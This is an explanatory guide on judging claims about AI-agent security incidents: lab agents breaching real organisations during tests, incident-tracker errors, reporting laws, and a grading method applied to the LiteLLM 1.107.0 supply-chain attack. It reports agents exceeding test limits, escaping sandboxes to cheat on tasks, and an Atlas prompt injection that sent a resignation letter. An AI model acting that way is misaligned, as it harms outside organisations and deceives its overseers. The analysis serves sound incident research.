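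Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under US computer crime law. Evidence that OpenAI's agents broke in doesn't establish whether OpenAI is legally liable for them.

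### Three cases disclosed late

Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion three days after it ended. Other cases took much longer, and each was late for different reasons.

**Anthropic.** On 30 July Anthropic reported that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, as far back as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Before that date an author could make only a general claim. The Decoder had reported, citing METR, that Anthropic's agents had escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies. Afterwards an author could write that Anthropic had admitted three intrusions. The admission is enough to establish that they happened, because it was against Anthropic's interest. It is weaker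 evidence that there were only three, because a company can count only the events it has found.

The report came nine days after OpenAI's announcement. That news may have led Anthropic to search its old test records or to publish something it already knew, but the dates alone can't show which.

In September, Google confirmed an incident in a test it had run in May, after a press report first made the incident public. Between the report and the confirmation, the right wording was that a news outlet had reported an incident and Google hadn't confirmed it. The confirmation established only what Google itself stated. If a journalist describes five details and the company confirms only "an incident", the other details still rest on the journalist's sources.

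On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government was told on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

Those 84 days contain two different delays. For at least six weeks OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done, which is a failure of monitoring. The news then took another 10 to 40 days to reach the government, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. A headline saying that OpenAI kept quiet for twelve weeks would misrepresent the first delay as concealment. It is accurate to say that the agent gained access to the portal, but the dates don't show what it did with that access, so a claim that it stole patients' records would need separate evidence.

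On 28 July OpenAI wrote that its review to date had found nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. It had not yet discovered the access to the portal, which had happened almost six weeks earlier. OpenAI's statement may still be correct, since it concerned severity and scale, but quoting it without "to date" would have made it sound final.

### Which laws require a report

Three laws now in force require companies to report some events of this kind. One is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53).

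| Law | Who must report what | Deadline | Does the report become public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most capable models report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No, though the office will publish anonymous yearly summaries from 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents to the European AI Office | Without undue delay | Not as a rule |
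| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | A first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 | Not as a rule, though the maker must inform affected users |

It is doubtful whether the Hugging Face intrusion met the Californian definition. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so lawyers could argue either way about whether it was such a test.

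The AI Act defines a serious incident as serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. This exemption could cover OpenAI's internal prototype, but GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, too late to cover the July intrusion. They also fall on the maker of the flawed product (JFrog, in the case of Artifactory), not on the company whose agent exploited the flaw. The law defines active exploitation as the work of a "malicious actor", and it isn't obvious that an agent trying to pass a test is one.

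### What a company's silence can show

An outsider can't tell from a developer's silence whether an incident occurred. Between May and September, for example, outsiders couldn't tell from Google's silence whether its test had gone as planned. On 18 July OpenAI had said nothing about its part in the Hugging Face intrusion because it didn't know it had one. A developer may also know of an incident and still be investigating, or it may have sent a confidential report to an authority that won't publish it.

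A lack of reports from victims is also weak evidence that no intrusion occurred. Hugging Face noticed its intruder because it had monitoring systems and staff who followed up. An organisation without them might never learn that an agent had used a password an employee left online. Even with complete logs of the attack, Hugging Face couldn't identify the agent's developer until OpenAI called.

Silence is better evidence that something didn't happen when the party could have noticed the event, has said where it looked, and would normally have published what it found. If Hugging Face reviewed its full logs and reported finding no further datasets opened, that would be some evidence that none were, but a bare "no comment" would not. A company's silence does show that it hasn't confirmed the claim, so an author can write a dated statement such as "OpenAI had not commented by 20 July" and change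 it when the company comments.

METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. If companies also published how many incidents they had logged and which tests they had searched, outsiders could distinguish a company that had searched and found no incidents from one that had simply not reported any.

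## Incident trackers: tracing entries back to their sources

Companies publish so little about incidents that many people look for cases in lists compiled by others. GitHub hosts many "awesome" lists, which are collections of links on a subject maintained by volunteers. One of them, "awesome-ai-agent-incidents", collects cases of AI agents that failed or were attacked. An entry may offer a name, a striking number and some links, which makes the list appealing as course material. Five of its entries are worth tracing because each contains a claim that somebody should have been able to document.

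### EchoLeak's 160 incidents and $200 million

The entry on EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, lists "160+ org-level incidents" and losses of "~$200M". It links to three pages, including *EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) Show us That AI Security is Challenging*, an article by Checkmarx, which sells tools for checking code. Neither figure appears in the article. Checkmarx instead writes that nobody found evidence of exploitation and that Microsoft knew of no affected customers.

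Another link leads to the academic case study by Reddy and Gujral, which doesn't contain the figures either. The remaining link is to the security firm Trend Micro, which neither ran Copilot nor found the flaw. If the figures do appear there, Trend Micro would have to explain how it counted victims, since Microsoft says there were none.

Together, the two figures imply an average loss of about $1.25 million per organisation. Losses of that size usually leave a record, such as a lawsuit, an insurance claim or a note to shareholders, but no such record is known for any of the 160 organisations.

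EchoLeak's inclusion in a list of attacks is easier to explain than the two figures in its entry. In their introduction, Reddy and Gujral describe it as prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration", which a hurried reader could take to mean that data was stolen from a real company. The figures may come from some other event or survey that somebody merged into the entry, but nobody has shown which. The result for both is therefore "no primary source found".

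### Three stories without a named victim

The "OpenAI Plugin Ecosystem Breach" supposedly hit 47 companies. In another entry, an attacker got a reconciliation agent, which matches financial records, to hand over 45,000 customer records. In a third, someone poisoned a company's purchasing agent with false information. No named victim, exact date or original document is known for any of these, so the result is again "no primary source found".

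The missing evidence counts more against some of these stories than others. If attackers had breached 47 companies through OpenAI's plugins, OpenAI would have had a reason to warn other customers, and at least one of the 47 would probably have said something. The 45,000 records should also have led to breach notices, because many countries and US states require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked. But the entry doesn't establish which law applied or whether the records were personal. A company that lost money through its own purchasing agent may have had no duty to tell anyone, so the lack of a document is only weak evidence against that story.

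Stories like these can start as hypothetical examples. A security firm describes what might happen to a typical company and adds a number or two for realism, and a later writer repeats the story without saying it was hypothetical. However, investigators also remove names from real cases to protect their clients, and the result looks much the same. It would be wrong to call any of the three invented unless an earlier, clearly hypothetical version turns up. An author can ask the list's maintainers for their source and leave the story out if they can't name one.

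### The resignation letter in Atlas

Atlas is OpenAI's web browser with a built-in AI agent. The list includes a case in which the agent sent a resignation letter on a user's behalf, and presents it as a real attack. This case has a primary source, a December 2025 OpenAI post about protecting Atlas from prompt injection.

According to OpenAI, the attack came from its own automated attacker, a language model it had trained to find such weaknesses. The attacker put an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the resignation letter. OpenAI presented this as an internal discovery and said it had since strengthened the agent.

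OpenAI demonstrated the weakness but didn't report that anyone had used it against a real person. The entry presents that demonstration as an attack. It is the easiest of the five to correct, because checking a single page settles the question and the list's readers could still use the example if it were labeled correctly.

### The same mistakes in better-known collections

Professional organizations, like volunteers, sometimes confuse demonstrations with attacks. The automated explanation in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024) calls a set of flaws a "realized" data theft, although the entry's summary credits researchers, including Johann Rehberger, with finding them. The OECD's entry on Claude Code, from a year and a half later, has the same problem, so the error doesn't look isolated. The network-security company Aviatrix lists EchoLeak as "exploited in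 the wild", which contradicts Microsoft and has no public evidence to support it.

The software-security non-profit OWASP (2025) publishes round-ups of exploits involving generative AI. Its list for the second quarter of 2025 has 14 entries, and the introduction openly warns that they include both "documented exploits and research efforts". The individual entries are less clear:

- **Tool poisoning in GPT-4.1.** OWASP writes that "attackers exploited" the model, but names no victim. The affected organisations are any platform that uses a common standard for connecting models to tools.
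- **CAIN and ViKing.** These appear as a campaign to manipulate chatbot answers and a wave of AI phone scams, both "global" and again without a named victim. The names, and ViKing's "high success rate", suggest systems that researchers built and tested.
- **DeepSeek.** The security firm Wiz found an open database with over a million records, and the Chinese company closed it within an hour of hearing from Wiz. OWASP calls this a breach but doesn't report that anyone else got in.

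Part of the problem is that every entry follows the same form, which requires a date, a place and the affected organisations even if no attack took place. For EchoLeak, OWASP entered "June 2025 (global)" and "Microsoft 365 enterprise clients". Microsoft and Aim published the flaw in June, but the entry reads as if a worldwide attack took place that month.

Exposure is just as easy to mistake for compromise. webpro255's *Awesome AI Agent Attacks*, a different volunteer list with a similar name, includes a scan by the company SecurityScorecard that found 40,214 copies of the personal AI agent OpenClaw reachable from the internet. SecurityScorecard considered about 63% of them vulnerable to remote code execution but linked only 549 (1.4%) to earlier breaches, and even those might have been breached through other software. People are still likely to repeat the 40,214 figure, as with the 230,000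 exposed Ray servers.

### Many links, one witness

The links in a tracker entry often lead back to the same source, so an entry with eight links may be no better supported than an entry with one. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page groups 34 reports under its entry for GTG-1002, the espionage campaign for which Anthropic was the main source. The number of reports shows how widely the story spread, but it isn't evidence for the 80–90% figure.

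The same thing happens on a smaller scale in webpro255's entry on HexagonalRodent, a North Korean group that used AI tools to write malware and infected 2,726 developers' machines. Only one of the entry's four links leads to Expel, the security firm that tracks the group under this name. The others lead to two news outlets and a cryptocurrency exchange. Some separate support comes from the coding company Cursor, which blocked the group's accounts, and from OpenAI, which confirmed that a few accounts had asked ChatGPT for help. Counting links wouldn't show that these two companies add evidence and the news outlets don't.

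Trackers also cite one another. The webpro255 entry on a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Studio lists PointGuard AI, a company that runs its own tracker, as a source. Another webpro255 entry, about a study of "routers" (services that pass requests to language models), cites both the study and the OECD's incident database. If PointGuard AI's tracker or the OECD's database later cited webpro255 for the same case, the two would seem to confirm each other although no one had added evidence. This circular citation is hard to notice from either list alone.

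Shared mistakes can reveal a common source. OWASP and Checkmarx both write that Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in its June 2025 monthly patches, although Microsoft had fixed the service in May. One may have copied the other, both may have used the same article, or they may have made the same natural guess separately, so the match is only a reason to look further.

Sources from respected organizations haven't always been reviewed. Some research notes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, are labeled as AI-assisted and not officially reviewed. webpro255 cites the Alliance's research lab among eight sources for a self-spreading npm attack, but readers can't tell from the entry whether that note was reviewed. Japan's IT promotion agency (IPA) is more open about this. Its *AIセキュリティ短信 2025年 7月号* (2026), a news digest that covers EchoLeak, begins with a notice that its cases follow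 the cited sources and that the agency doesn't guarantee their accuracy.

Disagreements between trackers can show which details need checking. In April 2026, outsiders got access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners. According to PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker*, they used a contractor's compromised credentials. According to webpro255, they guessed the address, and a contractor who knew the system confirmed the guess. Someone who had read only one of these accounts wouldn't have known to check how the outsiders got in.

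### What it takes to get on a list

These differences make more sense in light of the rules for admitting entries, which range from editorial review to no human check at all.

Human editors run the AI Incident Database, and each incident needs at least one supporting report. The editors hedge a lot, writing in the GTG-1002 entry that Anthropic "reportedly" identified a "purported" state-linked group that "allegedly" misused Claude Code. This keeps the database from overstating claims, but the hedging is equally strong for every claim, so readers can't tell from the wording which of Anthropic's claims are well supported.

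The database also stores copies of the reports. Dark Reading's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025) is report 5329, and the stored copy keeps the article's accurate wording that the flaw "could have enabled" attacks. The number identifies a report rather than an incident, so this entry shouldn't be counted as an attack.

MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, labels each case study as either an "incident" or an "exercise", meaning a test by researchers or a company's own security team. Someone counting real attacks can therefore leave out the exercises without interpreting each description.

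The *Agent Incident Registry*, from the AI security company Enkrypt AI, has the strictest published rules of these collections. Staff retrieve a source, quote it word for word and give the record a permanent number. Contributors have to supply the address of a primary source. The registry also marks realised harm separately and never gives that mark to a researcher's demonstration. Staff following these rules would have caught the Atlas error and probably the EchoLeak figures, because they would have had no sentence to quote. They would not catch an error in the source itself by following these rules. A quotation from a company's blog proves that the company wrote it, but someone still has to ask how the company knew.

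Large trackers usually get their size from automation. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* advertises more than 7,000 entries, each matched to several standard lists of AI risks. The instructions in *genai incidents*, the project's software package, describe two ways to add entries. A person can add one by hand and must include at least one working link. A contributor can also put a file of raw entries, in any reasonable format, into a folder, and a script merges them and removes duplicates. A working link doesn't show that the page supports the entry, and the links given for the EchoLeak figures would presumably have met the working-link requirement.

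AgentRisk, a much smaller list, goes further by letting AI agents approve submissions with "no human bottleneck". It also pays contributors in a digital currency for good entries. Its designers want other agents to read the list before acting, so a false entry could affect what an agent does as well as what a person believes.

| Collection | What gets in | How it separates demonstrations from real events |
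|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incidents that editors accept, with at least one report | By the wording of the entry |
| MITRE ATLAS | Case studies of attacks on AI systems | By a label, "incident" or "exercise" |
| OWASP round-ups | Online sources and reports sent to the project | A general warning in the introduction |
| PointGuard AI | Incidents and threats affecting AI applications and agents | In the text of many entries, but not in the score |
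| webpro255 | Incidents, breaches and vulnerabilities with source links | By the description only |
| *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* | Entries added by hand or imported automatically | No column for it in the main table |
| Enkrypt AI | Events with a source that staff have retrieved and quoted | By a separate mark for realised harm |

### What trackers are good for

Despite these faults, AI-agent exploits would be hard to study without trackers, because they record cases that official catalogues miss. In April 2026 webpro255 listed an attack in which GitHub comments could make coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub reveal secret keys. All three companies paid the researchers, but none published an advisory or requested a CVE number, so the attack did not appear in CVE records.

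Trackers can also be quick. On 22 April 2026 attackers published a malicious version of a command-line tool from the password manager Bitwarden, and it stayed available for about 90 minutes. The webpro255 tracker had an entry by 28 April, with a link to Bitwarden's own statement. A link like that is the most valuable part of an entry, because it leads readers to someone in a position to know what happened.

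A good entry can also help readers decide what to look for next. PointGuard AI reports that the OpenAI agent in the Australian Medicare portal retrieved unpublished aggregate statistics and no patient records. That would answer the important question of whether the agent retrieved patient records, so the next step is to find the OpenAI or Australian government statement that the claim came from.

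Comparing entries can reveal patterns that don't show in a single case. PointGuard AI lists an incident in August 2026 in which a Meta model exploited a flaw in a real company's service during a test. The entry links this incident and earlier ones at other laboratories to the same mistake by a testing supplier. If the companies' own statements confirm this, several apparently separate failures had one cause, which would be far more useful to know than the number of incidents.

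Attacks can also begin within hours of disclosure. webpro255 cites the security firm Sysdig for an attack on LMDeploy, software for running language models, that began 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared. Attacks on the programming notebook Marimo began within ten hours of disclosure. PointGuard AI reports that scanners started looking for a flaw in the agent software PraisonAI within four hours, though scanning is not yet an attack. Three examples are too few for an average, but they show that delaying a patch by a few days can matter.

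### Which counts hold up

The number of entries in a tracker depends on what its editors found and chose to include. PointGuard AI's tracker has eight entries for August 2026. Seven describe flaws or demonstrations, and only the Meta case involved a real outside system. Of the six entries for the first three weeks of October, four describe real attacks. A chart of total entries would show a slight drop from August to October, although the tracker recorded more real attacks in October.

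Severity scores don't show whether an attack took place. PointGuard AI gave 8.2 out of 10 to two flaws in the coding tool Cursor, without mentioning any attack. It gave 7.7 to the takeover of up to 20,225 Instagram accounts through Meta's account-recovery chatbot, and 7.5 to a controlled test on six AI browsers. The entries explain these differences, but someone who only sorted or averaged the scores would miss them.

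The date on an entry may also be older than some of its text. PointGuard AI lists the Hugging Face intrusion under 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI admitted its part. But the entry includes the figure of about 700 agents, which METR and Redwood published on 26 August. Someone evidently updated the text without changing the date. Anyone who cited the entry as evidence of what people knew in July would date the figure five weeks too early. The software behind *genai incidents* handles this better because it stores the date an entry was added separately from the date it was last changed.

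Counting reports instead of incidents inflates the total. In early 2025 the AI Incident Database had over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, or about four reports per incident. Some lists also include entries that are not events. webpro255 promises "Just facts with sources", but its dated entries include a survey of 418 organisations and a quarterly OWASP report. According to its entry, the OWASP report counts 450 prompt-injection incidents and 520 involving misused tools or excessive privileges. Some of these incidents may also have their own entries in the list.

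OWASP (2026) says the new edition of its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models is grounded in "thousands of real-world AI security incidents". According to ReversingLabs, a software-security company, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and one database of AI harms, then used automatic classifiers to sort the 6,639 that had enough detail. Most recorded flaws are never seen in an attack, so many of these records probably don't describe incidents in the ordinary sense.

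Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the project, said this was the first time in three years that it had enough data to influence the ranking. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. Comparing that judgement with the records was useful because they disagreed on the most prominent risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection kept first place although the records contained relatively few cases. Opinion and records matched closely on leaks of sensitive information.

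The gap has at least two possible explanations, and the counts alone can't show which is right. Practitioners may overrate prompt injection because the demonstrations are memorable. The records may also undercount it, since companies often fix hosted agents without a CVE and victims may never notice that an agent followed a stranger's instructions. The classifiers couldn't sort 1,075 records, or 14% of the collection, and if poorly documented attacks are common among them, that would distort the comparison further.

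A tracker can support a minimum count. If an author opens the sources for ten entries and finds confirmation from the victim or vendor for six, the author can accurately report "at least six confirmed cases." A tracker can also support a claim that attackers used a method repeatedly. For example, in two days of April 2026, webpro255 recorded three separate cases of malicious software packages that stole developers' passwords and keys.

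A claim about growth needs much more. The admission rules, the effort editors put into searching and the share of incidents that get reported would all have to stay the same. The last is unlikely in a period when new laws require reporting and laboratories have begun searching their old tests. To say that agents have become more dangerous to use, an author would also need to know how many agents were running, and no tracker records that. Totals of money lost are weaker evidence still. For example, PointGuard AI and webpro255 both mention $2 million in connection with the Vercel breach of April 2026, but that was the price a seller asked for the stolen data. Nobody has shown that anyone paid it or that Vercel lost that amount.

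## A procedure for grading a report and writing about it

An author who finds a case in a tracker still has to decide how much of the entry to repeat. Intelligence analysts have dealt with this problem for much longer, and two of their methods are useful here, though neither is enough by itself.

### Two existing ways to grade evidence

The Admiralty code, which comes from British naval intelligence and is now used across NATO, gives each piece of information a letter and a number. The letter rates the source, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable). The number rates the information, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean that the analyst can't judge, so they don't rank below E and 5.

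Rating the source and the information separately helps because a good source can pass on poor information, which a single grade would hide. An analyst might give Anthropic a B for its report on GTG-1002 but give a 6 to the report's unexplained claim that Claude did 80–90% of the work.

The letter mostly reflects the source's track record, but in AI-agent cases the source's access to the evidence usually matters more. Aim Labs knew a great deal about its own test of Copilot and nothing about whether anyone else had used the attack, but its claims about both would get the same letter. Someone in a hurry could also wrongly assign a 1 by counting news reports that repeat the same source as confirmation.

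The other method is to state a level of confidence. ICD 203, a directive for US intelligence agencies, separates probability and confidence, which ordinary language mixes up. Words such as "likely" (55–80%) express probability, while "high", "moderate" and "low" confidence describe how good the evidence and reasoning are. Analysts are not allowed to combine the two in one sentence.

Companies borrow these words for their threat reports, often without the definitions. The words are useful because a company can apply them to each judgement separately. Amazon, for example, could express high confidence that the MONAI Label flaw was new and only moderate confidence that the attacker had links to China. But readers learn how sure the company is without seeing its reasons.

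Both methods suit analysts who can see the raw evidence. Course writers and dataset compilers mostly see other people's summaries, so they also need to record who saw the evidence and whether anyone else has checked it.

### Seven steps

The procedure below is a proposal based on the cases so far. Nobody has tested whether two people who follow it would reach the same grades, so a team building a dataset should have two members grade a sample separately and compare the results.

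1. **Split the report into its claims.** The six claims in the first section are a starting point. Numbers and dates count as claims too.
2. **Find the earliest source for each claim.** Follow the links back to a document whose authors describe what they saw themselves.
3. **Ask whether that source could know.** Write down what it had access to, such as server logs, the malicious file or its own test.
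4. **Look for a second source with separate access.** A second article about the same blog post doesn't count.
5. **Look for disputes and corrections.** Check the update notes on the original page, later posts by the same people, and any reply from the other side.
6. **Grade each claim** with one of the four grades below.
7. **Record the date checked,** and save a copy of each page.

| Grade | When to use it | Earlier example |
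|---|---|---|
| Established | Outsiders can examine the evidence, or a party able to know supports the claim against its own interest, and no serious objection is unanswered | The EchoLeak flaw existed |
| Reported by one party | The source could know, but nobody else has checked, and it may be mistaken or gain from the claim | The agents needed about 11 minutes to write files through the MONAI Label flaw |
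| Disputed | A party able to know contests the claim and gives reasons | Ray's missing login check is a vulnerability |
| Untraced | A search found no source that could know | EchoLeak caused about $200 million in losses |

If a claim has only one source and someone seriously contests it, "disputed" takes priority. A denial is a separate claim and needs its own grade. For example, "EchoLeak hit 160 organisations" is untraced, while "no customers were affected" is reported by one party, Microsoft.

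"Untraced" describes the result of a search. If nobody has looked yet, the grade should stay blank, because a reader will take "untraced" to mean that somebody searched.

### A fresh example: LiteLLM 1.107.0

PointGuard AI's tracker entry of 21 October 2026 covers LiteLLM, a gateway between applications and language models. LiteLLM is an attractive target because one installation may hold keys for several AI providers. PointGuard AI reports that attackers used stolen maintainer tokens to publish a backdoored version, 1.107.0, on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages, and on Docker registries, which distribute ready-to-run copies of programs. It says that computers that ran the release "likely" had keys, passwords and cloud credentials stolen, and that they received tools for running code remotely.

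An author could easily attach the wrong evidence to this entry, because four other entries in the same tracker name LiteLLM. One of them, from 27 March, also concerns tampered releases, versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. Schaumann (2026), in a message to a security mailing list titled *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, gives two advisory numbers for the March case, GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76 and PYSEC-2026-2. An author who searches for "LiteLLM advisory" may find these first and cite them for the October release. A video summary on daily.dev adds to the confusion by wrongly listing the March versions as "1.27 and 1.28".

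ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* reports that the security firm GMO Flatt Security describes the October incident as separate from the March one. The causes also differ. According to Schaumann, the March attackers apparently got in through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. A writer therefore can't use a cause or culprit from March to fill a gap in the October account.

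#### The maintainers' two explanations

LiteLLM, the company behind the program of the same name, admitted in a notice published on 21 October that its own release pipeline had pushed out the malicious version. The company was in a position to know this and had no reason to invent it.

After two days, LiteLLM dropped its first explanation of how the attacker got the tokens. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reported on 22 October that the company believed the attacker had entered an internal LiteLLM server, probably through a recently patched flaw, and found the tokens in the server's logs. The company had seen Claude Code put such tokens into responses, which LiteLLM can record.

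On 23 October the company replaced this account. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, describe these steps:

1. On 27 May someone at the company put a configuration file in a public code repository by mistake. It contained the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. The team removed the file but never revoked the key.
2. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the platform and took a GitHub token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation.
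3. With that token, the attacker ran workflows that collected more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. The attacker switched off a restriction and pointed the release system at a malicious repository.
5. The attacker used one token to start the release and another to approve it. Approval normally needed a special account tied to a device in the office, but the company had relaxed that rule earlier in the week.

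Jensen and Wang "confidently assert" this sequence and call their post the canonical source. Their account embarrasses the company, which makes it more believable. But the company had published a different explanation two days earlier, and outsiders can't see the logs needed to tell which is right, so "reported by one party" seems the safer grade for the leaked key. Both explanations include stolen GitHub tokens, so that part of the tracker entry is established.

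Some articles still give the first explanation. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German report, traces the tokens to log files and mentions Claude Code's part in putting them there. It says LiteLLM had not confirmed how the attacker got in, which was accurate while LiteLLM was still investigating. Anyone who now cites it as an example of a coding agent causing a breach would be repeating an explanation the company has withdrawn.

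#### Who else could see the attack

Anyone who downloaded the release while it was available could examine it. GMO Flatt Security compared the files on PyPI with the source code LiteLLM had labelled 1.107.0 on GitHub and found three extra files on PyPI: cook.pth, cook.py and sitecustomize.py. These made the malware run whenever Python started, even if the user never opened LiteLLM. The code that collected secrets had about 1,200 lines and 16 modules for different kinds of data.

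The security firm Socket reached similar conclusions about what the malware was built to steal. According to Help Net Security, Socket warned that the code shows intent but doesn't prove that the attackers succeeded against any particular installation. The tracker's remark about remote code needs the same care. The release installed a component that could fetch more code from an address listed in a file on GitHub, but the file was empty when Socket checked it on 21 October. It isn't known whether the attacker ever sent anything through the component.

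The evidence of actual theft comes from Wiz. Its researchers saw the attacker use AWS credentials taken from victims' systems to check which AI models the accounts could access. In a few environments, the attacker also listed user accounts and access keys. Wiz sells cloud security, so it can plausibly see such activity, but it also gains from reporting it.

Two articles disagree about when the tests began. Help Net Security writes that they began about four and a half hours after the data left victims' systems, while Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, counts the same period from the upload of the package. An author who needs the figure should check Wiz's own post; otherwise, "within hours" is enough.

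#### Downloads are not victims

Martin also writes that the attack "is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users". He doesn't say who believes this. The only figure of that size in his article is Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. That count came from ClickPy, a public service for PyPI statistics, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*.

The count of 49,000 downloads is plausible. Socket puts LiteLLM's normal traffic at about 23 million downloads a week, or roughly 230,000 in the 101 minutes that Wiz says the release was available. The malicious version's downloads would be about a fifth of that, which makes sense if many users had pinned an older version. But automated systems may download the same package many times a day for one company, so 49,000 downloads could mean far fewer victims. The count also leaves out people who got the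 Docker images.

#### The registry record and any advisory

PyPI would be the best source for when the release was uploaded and quarantined, but the published times come from other parties. Wiz gives 11:39 UTC for the upload and 13:20 for the quarantine. Jensen and Wang give about 11:40 for the upload and say the release was frozen by 13:23. These times agree closely enough for most purposes.

PyPI's own record has not yet been checked, and the GitHub, OSV and CVE databases have not yet been searched for an entry on version 1.107.0, so an author can't yet say that no advisory exists. Even a completed search that found no CVE would mean little, because CNAs may choose whether to assign CVE IDs to tampered products.

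The grades below reflect the sources as they stood in late November 2026:

| Claim | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI distributed a malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0 | Established | LiteLLM admits it, and GMO Flatt Security found the extra files |
| Docker images contained the malware too | Established | LiteLLM admits it, and Wiz also reports it |
| The attacker used stolen GitHub tokens | Established | LiteLLM's admission, unchanged in its second explanation |
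| The attacker got in with a key leaked in May | Reported by one party | Jensen and Wang, replacing an earlier explanation |
| The malware could steal keys and fetch more code | Established | Separate analyses by Socket and GMO Flatt Security |
| The attacker stole and tested some AWS credentials | Reported by one party | Wiz |
| Most computers that ran the release lost credentials | Untraced | No source in the chain counts them |
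| The attack hit tens of thousands of users | Untraced | The known figure counts downloads |
| A named group was responsible | No claim to grade | Martin calls the attacker unidentified |
| PyPI's own record and any advisory for 1.107.0 | Blank | Still to be checked |

The tracker entry is fairly accurate. Its first sentence is right. The claim marked "likely" in its second sentence is a reasonable guess from how the malware works, but the entry gives no count to support it. A corrected version might read: "On 21 October 2026 an attacker used stolen GitHub tokens to publish a malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0. Wiz reports that the attacker tested some stolen AWS credentials within hours. The number of victims is unknown."

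### How strict to be about which cases to admit

Anyone who compiles a course or dataset also needs a rule for which cases to include. Three fairly common policies would each have handled LiteLLM differently.

#### Only officially confirmed cases

Under the strictest policy, an editor lists a case only after the vendor or a public authority confirms it. Students and researchers then get few invented attacks, and the editor can defend every entry with a document. This policy would have kept out the claim that 47 companies were breached through OpenAI's plugins.

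It would also keep out real cases, such as the file theft through Claude's approved addresses, which has no known CVE, and would in effect let vendors decide which of their failures students learn about. Requiring a listing in an official catalogue such as KEV would exclude even more cases, because KEV accepts only flaws that have a CVE number.

Vendors may also delay confirmation deliberately. In October 2026 LiteLLM announced a private registry to give organisations fixes for its most severe flaws before it publishes the patch and the advisory. The company argues that attackers with AI agents can quickly turn a public patch into an exploit. That is a sensible reason to wait, but a strict collection will have no entry for such a flaw in the meantime.

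Official confirmation doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Amazon's first bulletin on Amazon Q described a successful attack as an attempt, and LiteLLM's first explanation came from the company itself. In March it was also unclear what counted as confirmation, because LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) had "Suspected" in its title and still described the incident as under active investigation three days later.

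This policy suits the core examples of a course. A teacher needs perhaps ten good cases, so leaving out some real ones does little harm, while a false one may stay in the slides for years. The course should still include one or two disputed cases, such as Ray, and present them as disputed.

#### Reproducible evidence without the vendor's agreement

A second policy accepts a case if other people can repeat the test or examine the same files, whatever the vendor says. Its main advantage is that a vendor with a reason to deny the exploit can't keep the case out. In March the researcher Rami McCarthy took only hours to document LiteLLM's malicious file and the address that received the stolen data, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. Anyone with a copy of the package could check the file.

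The policy fails for hosted services such as Copilot, so applying it strictly would exclude EchoLeak, one of the best-documented flaws in the field. It would also exclude most claims about attackers and damage. For an incident like LiteLLM's, a saved copy of the release can prove what the malware could do, but not what it took.

It can also let in flaws that hardly matter. A researcher can often build an installation in which an attack works, even if no real user would install the product that way. The CVE Program anticipates this in its pilot for AI laboratories, where it suggests asking a model, among other things, whether an environment that permits the attack is "guaranteed or even likely". It also recommends that records state the configuration and login requirements an attack depends on.

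This policy suits a research dataset best, if the dataset keeps demonstrations and attacks in separate columns. Researchers can then filter the cases for their own question, and they lose more from a systematic gap than from a few clearly labeled doubtful entries. The dataset should also admit officially confirmed cases, because otherwise it will include almost no hosted products. It should publish its admission rule so that nobody mistakes a change in the rule for a change in the number of attacks.

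#### Publish early, with labels

Publishing quickly is most justified while an attack is still going on. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) went online at 13:41 UTC on 21 October. The malicious Docker images stayed available until 14:20, so a reader who acted at once could still have avoided them. Waiting for the full root cause would have delayed publication by two days.

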